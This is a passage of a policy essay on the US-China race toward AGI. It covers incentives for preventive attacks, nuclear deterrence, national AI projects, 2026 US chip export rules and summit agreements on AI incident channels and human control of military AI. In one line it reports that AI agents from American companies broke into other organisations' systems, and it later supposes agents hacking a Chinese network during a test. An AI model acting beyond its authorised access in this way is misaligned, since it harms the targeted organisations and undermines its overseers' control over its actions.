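How much a state would lose by coming second in the race depends partly on whether AGI could defeat its nuclear deterrent. Fearon doubts it could. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, which the research organisation RAND published with Perry World House, he points out that an attacker could never test a plan to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, or keep their controls off any network an attacker could reach. Even a state made enormously rich by AGI could not safely invade a country with nuclear weapons. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological weapons.

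Leaders who agreed with Fearon would expect to lose less by coming second. If that reduced L from 100 to 30, the left side of the inequality would be only 4.5 even with p at 0.3.

But leaders act on what they believe. Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues add that this fear could make states quick to shoot in a crisis that began over something else. A weaker state might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons so that an attacker could not prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, known as the "dead hand". An AI in that role might miss something a person would have understood, or an enemy might manipulate it.

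Rendall and colleagues also see ways AI could make war less likely. It could help inspectors monitor an arms agreement, and it might be less prone than people to emotional mistakes. But states would need AI they trusted to do this work, and they might not have it until the most dangerous part of the race was over.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree in the RAND collection about whether a faster race would be safer. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI when states don't know what their rivals can do. She suggests that a faster and more open race could reduce that danger by giving everyone similar expectations. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the speed is itself the danger, because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security.

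Kreps's case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. In the earlier example, leaders who expected to learn more within a year had a reason to wait, and openness would give others the same reason. But leaders who thought a rival might win within months would have little time to learn anything. A fast race would also give states more reason to hide their progress, which might prevent the openness she argues for.

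### How government control changes the calculation

Mueller describes three ways a state can discourage an attack on an AGI project: protect the project, threaten to retaliate, or reassure rivals and reward them for leaving it alone. In the inequality, protection lowers q, a threat of retaliation raises C, and reassurance lowers p or L. A national project would affect all four variables, sometimes in both directions. The table gives a rough judgement of these effects.

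| Part of the calculation | How a national project could encourage an attack | How it could discourage one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that an attack works (q) | Puts the work in a few large sites | Guards those sites better |
| Chance of dominance (p) | Pools chips and researchers | Can accept limits and let inspectors check them |
| Loss from dominance (L) | Gives the armed forces first use of AGI | Can share benefits and promise not to interfere |
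| Cost of attacking (C) | Does little to expose covert sabotage | Makes retaliation for an open attack more likely |

The best argument that a national project would be safer from attack than a company is that American leaders would find an attack on a national laboratory much harder to ignore. If China damaged an OpenAI data centre, American leaders might argue about whether to risk a war over private property.

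Suppose that with private companies p is 0.15 and C is 10. The left side is then 7.5, which is less than C, so China has no reason to attack. If a national project doubled p to 0.3, the left side would rise to 15. China would still have no reason to attack if the project also raised C to 20, but it would if C rose only to 12. Covert sabotage is harder to deter this way, because the United States might not be able to prove who did it.

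Mueller's methods can also conflict, since hiding a data centre from attackers also hides it from inspectors. A secret national project would therefore lose much of the benefit of having a government accountable for broken promises. Two states in a trust dilemma would need that accountability.

A government could also offer to let a rival state inspect private laboratories. The work would then stay spread across several companies, and the rival would have less reason to see it as a weapons programme.

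Government control would also change how other states interpret accidents. In 2026, AI agents from several American companies broke into other organisations' systems. If a private laboratory's agents broke into a Chinese power company, the US government could say it had known nothing about it. Chinese officials would be much more likely to see an act of war if the agents belonged to a government project, although they would at least know whom to contact.

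### New limits on China's access to chips

Three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that these rented chips could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

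The new rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The unit is based on how fast a chip calculates.

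Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China may buy under licence, scores a little under 16,000, so the limit equals about 760 of them. At 40% of their top speed, those chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which President Biden's order had required companies to report a training run. Chinese companies can still rent enough chips for small projects without a licence, but they would need one to rent enough for a frontier model.

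The rule also covers chips already in foreign data centres if their owners start using them for large Chinese customers. Suppliers must find out who the customers are. If a data centre won't tell them, regulators will presume the supplier knew about a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will also generally need a licence, because officials think smugglers are more likely to divert chips from there to China.

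The rule might add little to the American lead. If China lost a quarter of its computing power and could replace none of it, the loss would set it back about a month and a half at the growth rate used earlier. The delay could be longer for a company that depended on rented chips for its largest training runs.

The same rule gives American leaders less reason to fear that China will gain dominance, and so less reason to attack, but it gives Chinese leaders more reason to fear American dominance. Chinese leaders also have less to lose from a war that stopped chip production in Taiwan, because American rules already keep the best of those chips from them.

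American officials may learn more about Chinese work in foreign data centres, since suppliers will have to check and record who uses the chips. But if Chinese companies move that work to China, officials will find it harder to track, and they already track Chinese work poorly. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. If DePue is right, the earlier controls were failing badly to keep restricted chips from Chinese developers.

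China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and that China could also resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which it had suspended until late November. Such trade restrictions would be a typical response in a security dilemma, but they are far milder than sabotaging a data centre.

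### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

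The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network during a badly designed test, Washington could explain what had happened and help stop them before Beijing retaliated. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, because a government that had ordered the attack would probably say the same thing. The channel would do little to prevent a deliberate attack on an AGI project, since the attacker would not give advance warning.

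After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first limit would rule out air defences that automatically fire at incoming missiles, while the second might allow them.

According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, a broader aim than the one Bessent described. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that the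 two sides would draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability".

Even a written rule about human involvement would be hard for governments to check. An inspector watching a missile crew might see an officer press a button, but could not tell whether the officer had thought about the decision or just accepted the computer's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless states clearly define which decisions people must make.

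If both sides kept the agreement, a computer error would be less likely to start a war. The agreement would do almost nothing to reduce the risk of a preventive attack, because human leaders would order one themselves. It doesn't limit how quickly either country can develop AGI or let either inspect the other's training runs, so it gives neither a better estimate of p.

The two governments also describe the contest differently. At the September summit, Xi said they should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. He may be right, since the agreement weakens neither side's position in the race, but this is also why it was easier to reach than a limit on training would be.

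Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their officials could use the dialogue to define an AI incident, or to agree that each country will notify the other before starting an unusually large training run. Neither step would need inspectors. A government could cheat by not reporting a run, but if its rival later found out, others would be less likely to believe its next promise.
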